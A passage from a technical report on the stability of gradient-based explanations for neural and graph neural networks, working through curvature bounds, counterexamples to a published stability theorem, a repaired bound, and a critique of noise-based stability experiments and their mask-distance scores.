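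The three-node example shows how much direction can matter even in one layer. With the neighbour's features fixed, W_self has norm 2 and the readout (2, 4) has norm 4.47, so the curvature bound for the target's features is 2² × 4.47 / 4 = 4.47. The true value is 2. Singla and Feizi's method for networks with one hidden layer recovers this value exactly. In these networks, the only part of the curvature that depends on the input is σ″, so they set each σ″ to its extreme value separately and use the weight matrix itself instead of its norm.

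In deeper networks, the bound can be far larger than the measured Hessian norm. For a softplus image classifier with β = 10, trained without a weight penalty, Dombrowski and colleagues list a weight norm of 30 and a Hessian norm of about 504. If each of its six weight layers had norm 30, the formula would give a bound of roughly 5 × 10¹⁶. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a Hessian norm measured on data may be well below the worst case over all inputs, but a bound that large would still be useless for judging an explanation.

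### ReLU has no curvature bound

The bound for softplus is proportional to β, so raising β from 1 to 1,000 increases the bound from 0.75 to 750. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit.

Dombrowski and colleagues work around this by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike with no width and an area of 1. Inside the integral, each spike contributes a finite jump where the path crosses a corner. Their second theorem assumes a path along which the output stays constant, and it limits the squared change in the gradient:

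‖∇s(x) − ∇s(x′)‖² ≤ (number of corners crossed) × ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖².

The lender's formula, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), fits this setting. The applicant can move from (0.901, 0.900) to (0.901, 0.901) and then to (0.900, 0.901). The score stays at 0.901 throughout, and the path crosses one corner. The two weight matrices have Frobenius norms √3 and √2, so the theorem limits the change in the gradient to at most 2.45, and the actual change is 1.41.

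The size of the perturbation does not appear in this theorem, so a smaller perturbation lowers the bound only if it crosses fewer corners. Each gradient is no longer than the product of the norms, so two gradients differ by at most twice that product. The theorem improves on this only when the path crosses fewer than four corners. Its proof also has a gap, because the last step replaces the square of a sum with a sum of squares, dropping cross terms that can be positive. The triangle inequality gives a valid bound of one full product of norms for each corner, but this improves on twice the product only when the path crosses a single corner.

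Another option is to explain a smoother network. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, keep the ReLU network for predictions but replace ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation, and find that a β of around 1 works well. The lender's formula becomes x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂). The gradient then moves only from (0.50025, 0.49975) to (0.49975, 0.50025), so both explanations attribute the refusal about equally to debt and credit use. Someone near the corner may find that more useful than either original explanation. However, the smoothed formula gives this applicant a score of 1.59 instead of 0.901, so the guarantee applies to a different function from the one used for the decision.

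### Smaller norms with the same ranking

A curvature bound can be small just because the gradients are small. For example, dividing the readout by 100 divides every score, gradient and Hessian by 100. In the last row of the table, the curvature bound falls from 263 to 2.6, and the instability falls by the same factor. But every feature keeps its place in every ranking, so the top-k overlap between any two explanations stays the same. Dividing all the class scores by 100 also leaves the predicted classes unchanged, although the probabilities move closer together.

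*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) separates curvature from gradient size by defining normalised curvature as the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. In a network with one unit per layer, this division cancels one copy of each layer's factor. The term for each nonlinearity then includes the factors of the layers before it once, and none from the layers after it, including the readout. For wider networks, the paper's bound keeps this form but multiplies each layer's term by the layer's width, which makes it loose in a different way.

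The 2019 theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues also does not depend on the readout's scale, because it concerns the gradient divided by its own length. For softplus networks, this normalized gradient changes by at most β times a constant that depends on the weights, times the distance between the inputs. The theorem requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length, since a very short gradient can reverse direction after a tiny change. The distance is measured along the surface where the output is constant, and it can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs.

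Two gradient entries keep their ranking if the gap between their absolute values is larger than the most it can shrink. If the gradient changes by at most C‖δ‖, the gap can shrink by at most √2 C‖δ‖. In the three-node example, the target's entries have absolute values 2 and 3, and C is at most 4.47. The second feature therefore stays ranked first for any change to the target's features smaller than 1/(√2 × 4.47) = 0.16. The smallest change that reverses the order is about 0.49, so the guarantee covers roughly a third of that distance. Dividing the readout by 100 divides both the gap and C by 100, so the 0.16 does not change.

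The sharpness of softplus, β, is also meaningful only in relation to the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a network with β = 10 has an exact copy with β = 1, whose first-layer weights are 10 times as large, whose readout is 10 times smaller, and whose biases in the layers between are correspondingly larger. The two networks have identical explanations, so a sound bound should not be lower for the copy just because its β is smaller. The Hessian bound is the same for both because it contains the square of the first layer's norm, which grows by a factor of 100 and cancels the tenfold reductions in the readout and in β. In practice, however, they find that the weight norms of trained networks stay much the same when β changes.

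### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients multiplies x − x̄ by the average gradient between the baseline x̄ and x. Perturbing x by δ changes both factors. The norm of the average gradient is at most the Lipschitz constant K, so the change in x − x̄ contributes at most K‖δ‖ to the change in the explanation.

For the change in the average gradient, look at the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input. The perturbation moves it by only αδ, so its gradient changes by at most αC‖δ‖. The average of α between 0 and 1 is a half. If R is the largest distance between any feature and its baseline value, then

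‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ ( K + ½ C R ) ‖δ‖.

The corresponding factor for gradient times input is K + C R, where R is now the largest absolute value of any feature. In the middle row of the table, with R = 1, the factors are 22 for integrated gradients and 36 for gradient times input. Neither is directly comparable with the plain gradient's 28, because multiplying by the features changes the units.

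Averaging gradients along a path does not make explanations of a ReLU network stable. With a baseline of zero, the paths to (0.901, 0.900) and (0.900, 0.901) stay on opposite sides of the corner in the lender's model. Integrated gradients therefore assigns (0.901, 0) before the change and (0, 0.901) after it, reversing the explanation as completely as the plain gradient does.

### Layer normalisation can undo small weight norms

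Layer normalisation adds a factor that the weight matrices do not show. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, proves that its Jacobian has spectral norm at most

1/√(variance + ε),

where the variance is that of the activations and ε is the small constant in the software. The proof splits the Jacobian into three parts. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a change, and neither does the correction for the way the standard deviation responds. That leaves division by √(variance + ε) as the only part that can enlarge anything. With three or more activations, some changes affect neither the mean nor, to first order, the standard deviation, and they grow by exactly this factor.

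The activations 0, 1 and 2 give a factor of 1.2. Moving them closer together, to 0.999, 1 and 1.001, raises it to about 306 if ε is 0.00001, and to about 1,225 if ε is zero. When all the activations are equal, only ε limits the factor, to about 316. Without ε there is no finite Lipschitz constant, as *LipsFormer* (2023) also notes. For the case without ε, *ModHiFi* (2025) assumes that the centred activations stay at least some distance r from zero, which restores a finite constant.

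Published constants can differ greatly. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) gives a constant of 1/√ε times the largest learned scale times the number of activations. For 64 activations and a scale of 1, that is about 20,000, compared with 316 from Than's result. Than leaves out the learned scale. Including it would multiply 316 by the scale's largest absolute value.

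Layer normalisation can amplify changes in gradients more than changes in outputs. If ε is negligible, shrinking the activations' spread by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the slope of layer normalisation by 1,000 and its second derivatives by a million. A bound on the network's curvature therefore needs an extra term for each layer normalisation, and the terms for later bends must also include the factor above.

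After training, batch normalisation divides each activation by a fixed number, so it adds no curvature of its own. Srinivas and colleagues give its Lipschitz constant as one over the smallest of those numbers. Than's lemma uses the Euclidean norm of the vector containing the reciprocals of all those numbers, which overstates the spectral norm.

Than's main argument is that normalisation makes networks less sensitive, and the same formula supports this when the variance is large. Activations with a standard deviation of 10 give a factor of 0.1. Small weights have the opposite effect, because they reduce the standard deviation and so increase the factor. Suppose a graph convolution without biases feeds into layer normalisation, and someone divides its weight matrix by 10. The activations and their standard deviation both shrink by a factor of 10, so the normalised values stay the same, apart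 from the effect of ε. The network's predictions and explanations don't change, and the explanations are just as unstable, even though one of the network's weight norms is ten times smaller.

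## The stability theorem for graph networks and the gaps in its proof

One published bound for graph networks does concern the gradient. Theorem 2 of Agarwal and colleagues limits how far a plain gradient explanation can move when the target node's features change from x to x′:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ γ ‖x′ − x‖.

In the proof, f is the training loss, and the constant γ is a product of weight norms and the prediction error. The theorem suggests that networks with small weight norms have stable explanations. This is partly right, but the theorem as stated is false.

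The stability proof makes assumptions about the architecture beyond message passing, and the bound fails when they do not hold. *Towards a Rigorous Theoretical Analysis and Evaluation of GNN Explanation Methods* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021), an early version of the paper, described its bounds as making no such assumptions. The counterexamples and the repaired bound below are original calculations, not published results.

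### How the proof reaches its constant

The proof starts with the two-layer softplus network described earlier and the cross-entropy loss. Let W_fc be the weight matrix of the ordinary layer, and let z be the vector that enters softplus:

z = W_self x + W_nbr Σ x_v.

The slope of softplus is the sigmoid function σ, so the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = W_selfᵀ ( σ(z) ∘ W_fcᵀ (ŷ − y) ).

Here ŷ is the vector of class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The perturbed copy has the same formula with z′ in place of z and, in general, ŷ′ in place of ŷ. Agarwal and colleagues use the same ŷ in both, because their definition of stability covers only perturbations that do not affect the prediction. The two gradients then differ only in their sigmoid values:

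∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = W_selfᵀ ( (σ(z′) − σ(z)) ∘ W_fcᵀ (ŷ − y) ).

The last step replaces every factor with its norm. Sigmoid values change by no more than their inputs do, and the inputs change by W_self(x′ − x). This brings in a second copy of the norm of W_self. With spectral norms, the result is

γ = ‖ŷ − y‖ ‖W_fc‖ ‖W_self‖².

For a network with L message-passing layers, Agarwal and colleagues give a longer product without deriving it:

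γ = ‖ŷ − y‖ ‖W_fc‖ ‖W_self,1‖² ‖W_self,2‖ ⋯ ‖W_self,L‖.

In the three-node example, suppose class A is correct. The error ŷ − y has norm 0.28, W_fc has norm 5.84 and W_self has norm 2, so γ is about 6.6. The gradient changes at a rate of 0.24 at that point, which is well below γ, so the bound holds there.

The main text instead describes the error factor γ as the difference between the predictions for the original and the perturbed node. Taken literally, this would make γ zero whenever the prediction stayed the same, so no explanation could change in those cases. The appendix version must be the intended one.

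### What the theorem gets right

The squared norm of W_self belongs there for the same reason as in the Hessian bound, and larger weight norms do allow less stable gradients.

Larger weights do not always make gradients less stable, although explanations become less stable as weights grow according to the paper's proof sketch. For example, a single softplus unit with a weight of 10 and a feature value of 5 has an input of 50. Softplus is almost perfectly straight there, so the gradient of the unit's output hardly changes. The curvature bound for this unit is still 10²/4 = 25.

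Two shortcuts in the proof are harmless. Agarwal and colleagues drop the neighbours' contribution to z, arguing that the chance of rewiring an edge is very small. That contribution does not cancel, because it is inside the sigmoid. Between inputs of 5 and 5.1, the sigmoid rises by 0.0006, but a neighbour contribution of −5 would shift the inputs to 0 and 0.1, where it rises by 0.025. Both increases are below the limit of 0.1 that the proof uses, so the final inequality still holds. The proof also assumes that the sigmoid has a Lipschitz constant of 1, when the true value is 1/4. This makes γ four times as large as necessary.

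Dropping the neighbours is harmless only if the edges and the neighbours' features stay fixed. Rewiring an edge without changing the target's features leaves the right-hand side of the theorem at zero, but it can still change the explanation. The paper's definition of stability allows such rewiring, so the theorem covers only some of the changes the definition allows.

### Lipschitz activations are not enough

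Theorem 2 requires the activation σ to be Lipschitz continuous. In the proof, however, σ denotes the sigmoid, which is the slope of the activation. The proof therefore requires the slope to be Lipschitz, a much stronger condition that softplus meets and ReLU does not.

The lender's formula is a counterexample. Suppose a sigmoid turns the score into a probability of refusal. When the applicant's explanation flips from debt to credit use, the score does not change, so the probability and the prediction error don't change either.

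The error multiplies both sides of the inequality, so it cancels. Without it, the gradient changes by 1.41, while the theorem's bound is 0.005. The actual change is about 270 times larger than the bound, and a smaller shift across the corner would increase this ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the bound on networks with ReLU, which the proof does not cover, and reported no violations. Their noise had a standard deviation of 1, which produces large shifts that are unlikely to expose this gap. In the lender's formula with positive features, the gradient never changes by more than 1.41 times the error. The theorem's limit is higher than that for any shift longer than 0.38, so the bound fails only for small shifts, which are the ones a definition of stability concerns.

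### The probability can change when the label does not

Holding ŷ fixed is a problem even with softplus. In the paper's notation, a bold ŷ is the vector of class probabilities and a plain ŷ is the predicted label. The definition of stability requires only that the perturbation not affect the "prediction", but the proof assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. Stability tests usually check only that the label stays the same, which doesn't guarantee that the probabilities do.

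These are very different conditions. With two classes and 27 features, as in the German credit data, keeping the probability exactly constant restricts the perturbed features to a 26-dimensional surface. Features perturbed with random noise will practically never lie on that surface.

A network with one feature and one sigmoid output shows how much this matters. The hidden unit uses softplus with a self weight of 1, the readout weight is 4, and a bias sets the score to 2 at x = 5. The network outputs the probability of the correct class. The table shows what happens when x rises by 0.1.

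| | x = 5 | x = 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.000 | 2.397 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Size of the error | 0.119 | 0.083 |
| Slope of softplus | 0.9933 | 0.9939 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.474 | −0.331 |

The label stays the same, but the gradient changes by 0.142. The theorem's upper limit is 0.119 × 4 × 1² × 0.1 = 0.048, about a third of that. Writing the output as a two-class softmax, with the other score fixed at zero, raises the limit to 0.067, which is still below the actual change.

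Almost all of the change in the gradient comes from the change in the probability ŷ. If ŷ had stayed at 0.881, the gradient would have changed by only 0.0003. The proof therefore bounds only this negligible part and omits the part caused by the change in ŷ.

The example is not unusual, since with the same score and hidden unit the bound fails for small shifts whenever the readout weight exceeds about 1.2. If the other class is correct, the error is 0.881 and the bound holds, because the gradient changes by 0.145 and the bound is 0.352. The stated bound is therefore most likely to fail when the network is correct and confident, since a small error makes γ small.

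### A repaired bound for one layer

The repair is to let ŷ change. Write D for the diagonal matrix of sigmoid values σ(z), e for the error ŷ − y, and D′ and e′ for their values after the perturbation. Adding and subtracting one term splits the change in two:

D′ W_fcᵀ e′ − D W_fcᵀ e = (D′ − D) W_fcᵀ e + D′ W_fcᵀ (e′ − e).

Agarwal and colleagues bound the part containing D′ − D. With the sigmoid's true constant of 1/4, this part contributes at most ¼ ‖W_fc‖ ‖W_self‖² ‖e‖ per unit of perturbation.

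The other part depends on how quickly the probabilities can change. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, use a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax. A constant of 1/2 is enough, because the Jacobian of softmax is the covariance matrix of a random vector with a single 1 among zeros, and no eigenvalue of that matrix exceeds 1/2. The probabilities therefore change by at most ½ ‖W_fc‖ ‖W_self‖ per unit of perturbation, and the backward pass multiplies this by ‖W_fc‖ ‖W_self‖ again. Together,

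γ = ‖W_self‖² ( ¼ ‖W_fc‖ ‖ŷ − y‖ + ½ ‖W_fc‖² ).

The readout weights now appear squared, so the published constant understates the effect of large readout weights. For a single sigmoid output, the factor of ½ becomes ¼. In the example above, the repaired constant is 0.119 + 4 = 4.119, which bounds the movement at 0.412, and the actual movement was 0.142.

Subtracting the average row of W_fc from every row can make the repaired bound much tighter. This changes neither the probabilities nor the gradient of the loss, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. In the three-node example, the rows are (2, 4) for class A and (0, 4) for class B. Subtracting their average gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the repaired constant falls from about 70 to 4.4. This is lower than the original theorem's 6.6 and is valid for every perturbation of the target's features.

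Explaining a class score instead of the loss removes the error from the gradient formula, and with it the term that the proof omits. For one softplus layer, the constant becomes ¼ ‖r‖ ‖W_self‖², where r is the class's row of W_fc. The original argument is sound in this case.

The paper also uses γ to analyze fairness. Theorem 5 bounds the difference between explanations before and after flipping a sensitive feature, such as binary gender, while everything else stays the same. The flip has size 1, so the bound is γ itself. Holding the probabilities fixed is even less justified here, because under the paper's definition of counterfactual fairness, explanations should differ when predictions do.

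The same small network gives another counterexample. If the bias is set so that the score is 2 when the sensitive feature is 0, flipping the feature from 1 to 0 lowers the correct class's probability from 0.989 to 0.881 and moves the gradient of the loss by 0.206. The theorem limits this change to 0.045. For the reverse flip, from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.477, although the two explanations and the distance between them are the same. The limit depends on the direction of the flip because γ uses the error at whichever input counts as the original.

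### More than one layer

The constant for L layers squares only the norm of the first layer. This accounts for the curvature of the first activation but not the curvature of later activations, each of which has its own term in the Hessian bound.

A network with two softplus layers shows the difference. To keep the probabilities out of it, let the explanation be the gradient of a score, so the error factor is 1, and let the readout weight be 1. The first layer has a self weight of 1 and ignores neighbours. The second has a self weight of 10 and a neighbour weight of −10. The target has one neighbour, whose single feature stays at 5. The score is then

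s = softplus( 10 softplus(x) − 10 softplus(5) ).

At x = 5, the input to the second activation is zero, where softplus bends most sharply. The gradient rises from 4.97 there to 7.25 at x = 5.1, a change of 2.29. Over this step of 0.1, the stated constant of 1² × 10 = 10 allows a change of only 1.0, while the full Hessian bound of (1² × 10 + 1² × 10²)/4 = 27.5 allows 2.75.

The second derivative at x = 5 is about 24.7, and all but 0.03 of it comes from the second activation. The product in the paper has no term for that activation.

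The stated constant remains valid for some networks because of the unused factor of 1/4. Ignoring the neighbours, the constant for the gradient of a score in a two-layer network is at least as large as the full sum whenever the second layer's norm is at most 3. With three layers, it is large enough if every norm is at most 1.3. Networks trained with strong weight penalties could meet these limits, but the limits get stricter with each added layer.

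Ignoring the neighbours is also a mistake once the network has two layers. The target's features reach its neighbours in the first layer and return to the target in the second. The paper's constant contains only self weights, so it omits this route.

The theorem fails for two linked nodes with one feature each and two layers in which every self weight is 0 and every neighbour weight is 1. The target's feature x passes to the neighbour and back, so the score is softplus(softplus(x)) = ln(2 + eˣ). The theorem's constant is zero here, which means the gradient should not change, but it rises from 0.333 to 0.356 when x rises from 0 to 0.1. If the target has ten neighbours that link only to it, all ten send the feature back, and the same change in x raises the gradient by 0.25.

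Using ‖W_self‖ + ‖A‖ ‖W_nbr‖ as each layer's norm, as in the Hessian bound for plain sums, covers the return paths. In the two-node example, the limit is then 0.05 and the actual change is 0.023. The networks in the paper's experiments had two or three message-passing layers, so their explanations included return paths that the theorem does not cover.

*On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) uses a layer-by-layer argument to bound how much a network's gradients differ between two sets of weights. It separately bounds the change in the node vectors at each layer and the change in the gradient passed back from one layer to the next. A proof for perturbed features would need to bound the same two changes, but with the weights fixed and the features changing.

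### Related theorems and a later repetition

The paper's stability theorems for its other two explainers do not involve the network's gradient. For GraphMASK, the bound is proportional to the change in the node vectors, but the proof assumes that the mean and standard deviation in layer normalisation are fixed after training, which is true of batch normalisation but not of layer normalisation. For GraphLIME, the bound requires a matrix of noise terms to be positive definite, but the proof checks this only for the vector of all ones. A 2 × 2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 1.1 elsewhere passes that check but is not positive definite, because its quadratic form is negative for (1, −1).

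Pereira and colleagues build on another of the paper's theorems, which is about faithfulness. Faithfulness compares the network's output on the full input with its output on the part that an explanation keeps. Bounding the difference between two outputs requires only an ordinary Lipschitz constant, so the gaps above do not affect such an argument. They also explain a linear substitute for the network, and the gradient of its score does not depend on the node features.

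*Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) also infers a Lipschitz gradient from Lipschitz layers. It introduces XPlore, which adjusts edges and node features by gradient descent to find counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to a graph that alter the network's prediction. To show that the search converges, the paper claims in Lemma 2 that the gradient of the prediction loss is Lipschitz if every layer is, and it explicitly includes ReLU. It gives the product of the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the layers as the gradient's Lipschitz constant.

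The lender's formula contradicts the lemma for ReLU because the formula's gradient jumps between inputs that can be arbitrarily close together. The product is also wrong for smooth networks. A single linear layer with a weight of 10, followed by a sigmoid and the cross-entropy loss, has a curvature of 0.25 × 10² = 25 where the probability is 0.5, while the product is 10.

The lemma also wrongly treats the first step of the network as linear in the edge changes and feature changes together. The network multiplies the two, so the effect of changing an edge grows with the size of the features, and the method places no limit on feature changes.

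De Sanctis and colleagues remark that they need only the existence of a constant, not its value, but no such constant exists for a ReLU network. A softplus network would have one if the features stayed within a fixed range, although it would be larger than the product they give. The mistake weakens the convergence guarantee but does not affect the experimental results for XPlore. The guarantee was already limited because, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge, it applies to a continuous version of the problem, while the actual method rounds each edge to present or absent.

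## Experiments with random noise on node features

One way to test an explanation's stability without a theorem is to add random noise to the node features, compute the explanation again and compare it with the original. The result depends on the amount of noise and on how the difference is measured. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two unrelated explanations would agree by chance.

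Researchers also use "stability" for two other tests. In one, they repeat the explanation on the same input to check whether the explainer itself involves randomness. In the other, they retrain the network and check whether the new explanations match the old ones. An explanation can pass either test and still change under noise. For example, the gradient of the lender's formula at (0.901, 0.900) is the same on every run, but it switches from debt to credit use when each feature moves by 0.001.

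### Measuring the difference between two explanations

The table applies five measures to that flip. The two measures that need a mask keep only the top feature.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value for the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient distance | Length of the difference between the gradients | 1.41 |
| Mask distance | Share of all features that only one of the two masks keeps | 1 |
| Top-k overlap | Share of the top k features that both masks keep | 0 |
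| Lipschitz ratio | Gradient distance divided by the length of the feature change | 1,000 |
| Relative ratio | Proportional change in the gradient divided by proportional change in the features | about 1,270 |

Multiplying every score and the cut-off by 100 would make the gradient distance and the Lipschitz ratio 100 times larger and leave the other three values unchanged. The mask measures change only when a feature enters or leaves the top k, so they miss any other change in the scores.

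Researchers can estimate a local Lipschitz constant by drawing many noisy copies of one input and reporting the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. This can underestimate the true maximum because the sample may miss the worst perturbation, and the shortfall can be large when there are many features. For a smooth network and small noise of a fixed length, the typical change in the gradient is proportional to the Frobenius norm of the Hessian divided by the square root of the number of features, while the largest possible change is proportional to the spectral norm. If the gradient at a Cora document, which has 1,433 features, responds to only one direction in feature space, typical noise moves it about 1/38 as far as the worst perturbation of the same length.

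The size of the noise matters just as much. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both features, the explanation for the applicant at (0.901, 0.900) flips in about 47% of the copies. For an applicant at (0.9, 0.5), whose debts are clearly the reason for the refusal, it practically never flips. With a standard deviation of 1, even this second applicant's explanation flips in about 37% of the copies that the lender would still refuse. Many of those copies describe impossible applicants, with a negative share of income going to debts. With noise that large, the experiment measures how the explanation varies across the whole range of inputs rather than how it responds to a small change.

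### Seven explainers and two random baselines

Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiments on nine datasets. Three describe people: German bank customers, defendants released on bail (recidivism) and credit-card holders (credit defaulter). Five are graphs of academic papers: Cora, PubMed, CiteSeer, ogbn-mag and ogbn-arxiv. The last, MUTAG, consists of molecules. For node classification, they trained GraphSAGE, a message-passing network.

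The experiments compared seven explanation methods: vanilla gradients, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, GraphMASK, GraphLIME, PGExplainer and PGMExplainer. PGExplainer trains a model to predict which edges matter, and PGMExplainer fits a probabilistic model to the network's predictions. Two baselines picked features or edges at random.

Each explanation kept the top 25% of features or edges. To perturb a node, the researchers gave each feature a 10% chance of receiving noise with a standard deviation of 1. The instability score is the mask distance between the original and perturbed explanations, averaged over the test nodes, so a lower score is better.

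On the credit defaulter graph, vanilla gradients scored 0.333, integrated gradients 0.140 and GraphMASK 0.036, compared with 0.426 for picking features at random (lower scores mean more stable explanations). On ogbn-arxiv, vanilla gradients (0.359) and integrated gradients (0.372) were barely more stable than random features (0.375).

The amount of noise behind these scores differs between datasets. On average, the procedure perturbs 1.3 of the 13 features in the credit defaulter graph and 143 of the 1,433 in Cora, so the noise has a typical length of about 1.1 in the credit defaulter graph and 12 in Cora. Cora's features are ones and zeros that record which words a document contains, so this noise is as long as the feature vector of a document that contains 143 of the 1,433 words. It also produces feature values such as −0.7, which no real document can have.

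The credit defaulter graph has the opposite problem. The noise leaves all 13 features unchanged in about a quarter of the copies (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). A gradient explanation of such a copy would be identical to the original explanation unless an edge had also changed. If the experiment included these copies and left the edges alone, the vanilla gradient's average over the remaining copies would be 0.333/0.75, or about 0.45, which is no better than random features.

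Noise with a standard deviation of 1 could also change some predictions. The paper's definition of stability excludes such cases, but its description of the experimental score includes no step that removes them. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from explanations that changed because the prediction did.

### How much two random masks agree

Suppose two masks each keep a share p of the features and have nothing to do with each other. A given feature is in the first mask but not the second with probability p(1 − p), and in the second but not the first with the same probability. The expected distance between the masks is therefore

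2p(1 − p),

which is 0.375 when p = 0.25. The scale effectively runs from 0 for identical masks to 0.375 for unrelated ones, not from 0 to 1.

The calculations below are this report's own and use the paper's published scores. If two masks each keep k of M features and share s of them, their distance is 2(k − s)/M, so each score corresponds to an average number of shared features. The published scores for random features also show how many features the masks kept. In most datasets, the scores match masks that keep 25% of the features, rounded up to a whole feature. Keeping 4 of 13 features gives 0.426 and keeping 32 of 128 gives 0.375, which are the reported scores. For Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer, random features scored about 0.18, which matches masks that keep 10% of the features instead of the stated 25%.

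| Dataset | Features kept | Shared by chance | Shared, vanilla gradients | Shared, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 7 of 27 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Recidivism | 5 of 18 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Credit defaulter | 4 of 13 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| ogbn-mag | 32 of 128 | 8 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 32 of 128 | 8 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Cora | 144 of 1,433 | 14 | 34 | not meaningful |
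| PubMed | 50 of 500 | 5 | 15 | not meaningful |
| CiteSeer | 371 of 3,703 | 37 | 108 | not meaningful |

On ogbn-arxiv, the vanilla gradient explanations before and after adding noise share nine of their top 32 features, while two random lists would share eight. The standard errors are about 0.001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but one extra shared feature would not help anyone who relied on the list.

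Raw scores are also misleading across datasets because the level of chance agreement differs. Vanilla gradients scored 0.154 on Cora and 0.222 on German credit, where lower means more stable, but random features scored 0.181 and 0.386 respectively. The gradient explanations therefore covered about 15% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement on Cora and 42% on German credit.

Neither gradient method is consistently more stable under noise. On the credit defaulter graph, integrated gradients keep three of the top four features, while vanilla gradients keep fewer than two. On ogbn-mag, vanilla gradients keep 12 of the top 32, while integrated gradients keep about as many as random lists would share. Integrated gradients multiply by the feature value, so noise in that value directly affects the result. This may explain some of the difference, although the multiplication can also keep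 a feature with a large value at the top.

The paper's fairness test, which flips only the sensitive feature, comes closer to a realistic small change. In that test, the vanilla gradient's mask distance was 0.137 on German credit, 0.173 on recidivism and 0.171 on credit defaulter. For credit defaulter, this means that flipping one of the 13 features replaced, on average, about 1.1 of the four top features in an explanation. Some of those replacements may be appropriate, because the flip can also change the prediction.

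### Scores that equal masks cannot produce

The table omits three scores, 0.894, 0.855 and 0.896, which are all higher than the distance can be. Two masks that each keep 10% of the features can differ on at most 20% of them, so the distance between them cannot exceed 0.2. Even if each mask keeps 25%, the limit is 0.5. In a separate experiment on predicting links in Cora, integrated gradients scored 0.747, which is also above the limit.

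The scores are close to 0.9 for Cora and CiteSeer and close to 0.75 for link prediction. These distances would result if one mask kept every feature and the other kept the intended 10% or 25%. Ties could cause this. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give an attribution of exactly zero to every word that a document does not contain, which is most of the dictionary. If the cut-off for the top 10% falls at zero and the software keeps everything at or above it, the mask includes all the features. This explanation is a conjecture, but whatever the cause, the scores cannot be distances between masks of the same size.

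The three impossible scores also affect one of Agarwal and colleagues' main conclusions, that the surrogate methods (GraphLIME and PGMExplainer) are the most stable group. Averaged over the eight node-classification datasets, the surrogates score about 0.22 and the two gradient methods about 0.37. Vanilla gradients alone average 0.24, so most of the gap comes from integrated gradients, and mainly from those three scores.

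GraphMASK's score of 0.036 on the credit defaulter graph calls for similar caution. Its scores of 0.600 on Cora and 0.742 on PubMed show that its masks did not always keep equal shares of 25% either. Masks that consistently kept nearly every edge could score very low without being stable. For example, two unrelated masks that each kept 98% of the edges would be only about 0.04 apart. Such masks could also explain why GraphMASK had the lowest unfaithfulness on this dataset, because the network would see nearly the full input.

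### Stability without faithfulness

On the credit defaulter graph, integrated gradients had an unfaithfulness (the change in the prediction when the network is given only what the explanation keeps) of 0.147, compared with 0.098 for random features and 0.092 for vanilla gradients. Integrated gradients was therefore the least faithful of the three methods, even though noise changed its explanations the least.

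On ogbn-arxiv, vanilla and integrated gradients both had an unfaithfulness of 0.528, and random features had 0.529. By this measure, their top 32 features captured barely more of what the network used than 32 random features did. This makes their instability less surprising, because if many different sets of features preserve the prediction equally well, noise can easily replace one set with another.

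The test may be too harsh on gradients because it sets the features outside the mask to zero. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the actual input, and setting 96 features to zero is not a small change. A feature can have a large gradient and still contribute little when its value is close to zero. But the same objection applies to using the top-ranked features to explain what the network relied on.

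### The measurements and weight norms

These experiments do little to test the stability theorem, because the theorem limits the distance between raw gradients while the scores compare masks.

The more direct comparison in the paper's appendix showed no violations of the theoretical limits, but it covers only the German credit dataset and three explainers (vanilla gradients, GraphLIME and GraphMASK). The median limit is about a tenth of a cruder worst-case limit, although a few limits for GraphLIME are much higher.

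Agarwal and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.72 between their theoretical bounds on unfaithfulness and the unfaithfulness they measured for nine explainers on one dataset. A similar calculation for stability would have only three explainers to rank, and these would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

Even a perfect correlation between explainers would not answer the question about weight norms, because the explainer varies in these experiments while the network stays the same. Answering it would require training several networks with different weight norms on the same data, applying the same explainer to each and comparing the instability. Comparing datasets does not help, because the number of features, the length of the noise and the chance level all change along with the network.

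### A stricter definition in GraphXAI

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduced GraphXAI, a software library for benchmarking graph explainers, and a generator of artificial graphs for which the correct explanation is known in advance. The paper's definition of instability differs from the earlier one in three ways.

- The perturbed copy must have the same predicted label, and the network's logits or internal vectors must also stay within a small distance of the original ones. This rules out most of the cases in which the label stays the same but the probability shifts, which the proof of the stability theorem had ignored.
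- The distance is the cosine distance between masks. For two masks of equal size, this is one minus their top-k overlap, so unrelated masks of 25% score 0.75 on average instead of 0.375.
- The score for each input is the largest distance over the perturbed copies, not a typical one.

A score based on the largest distance depends on how many copies someone draws. Suppose noise changes an applicant's top reason in 5% of copies. The average distance is 0.05 however many copies there are. The largest distance is 1 if the top reason changes in even one copy, which has a 64% chance of happening in 20 copies and a 99% chance in 100. Two studies that use the largest distance are comparable only if they use the same number of copies.

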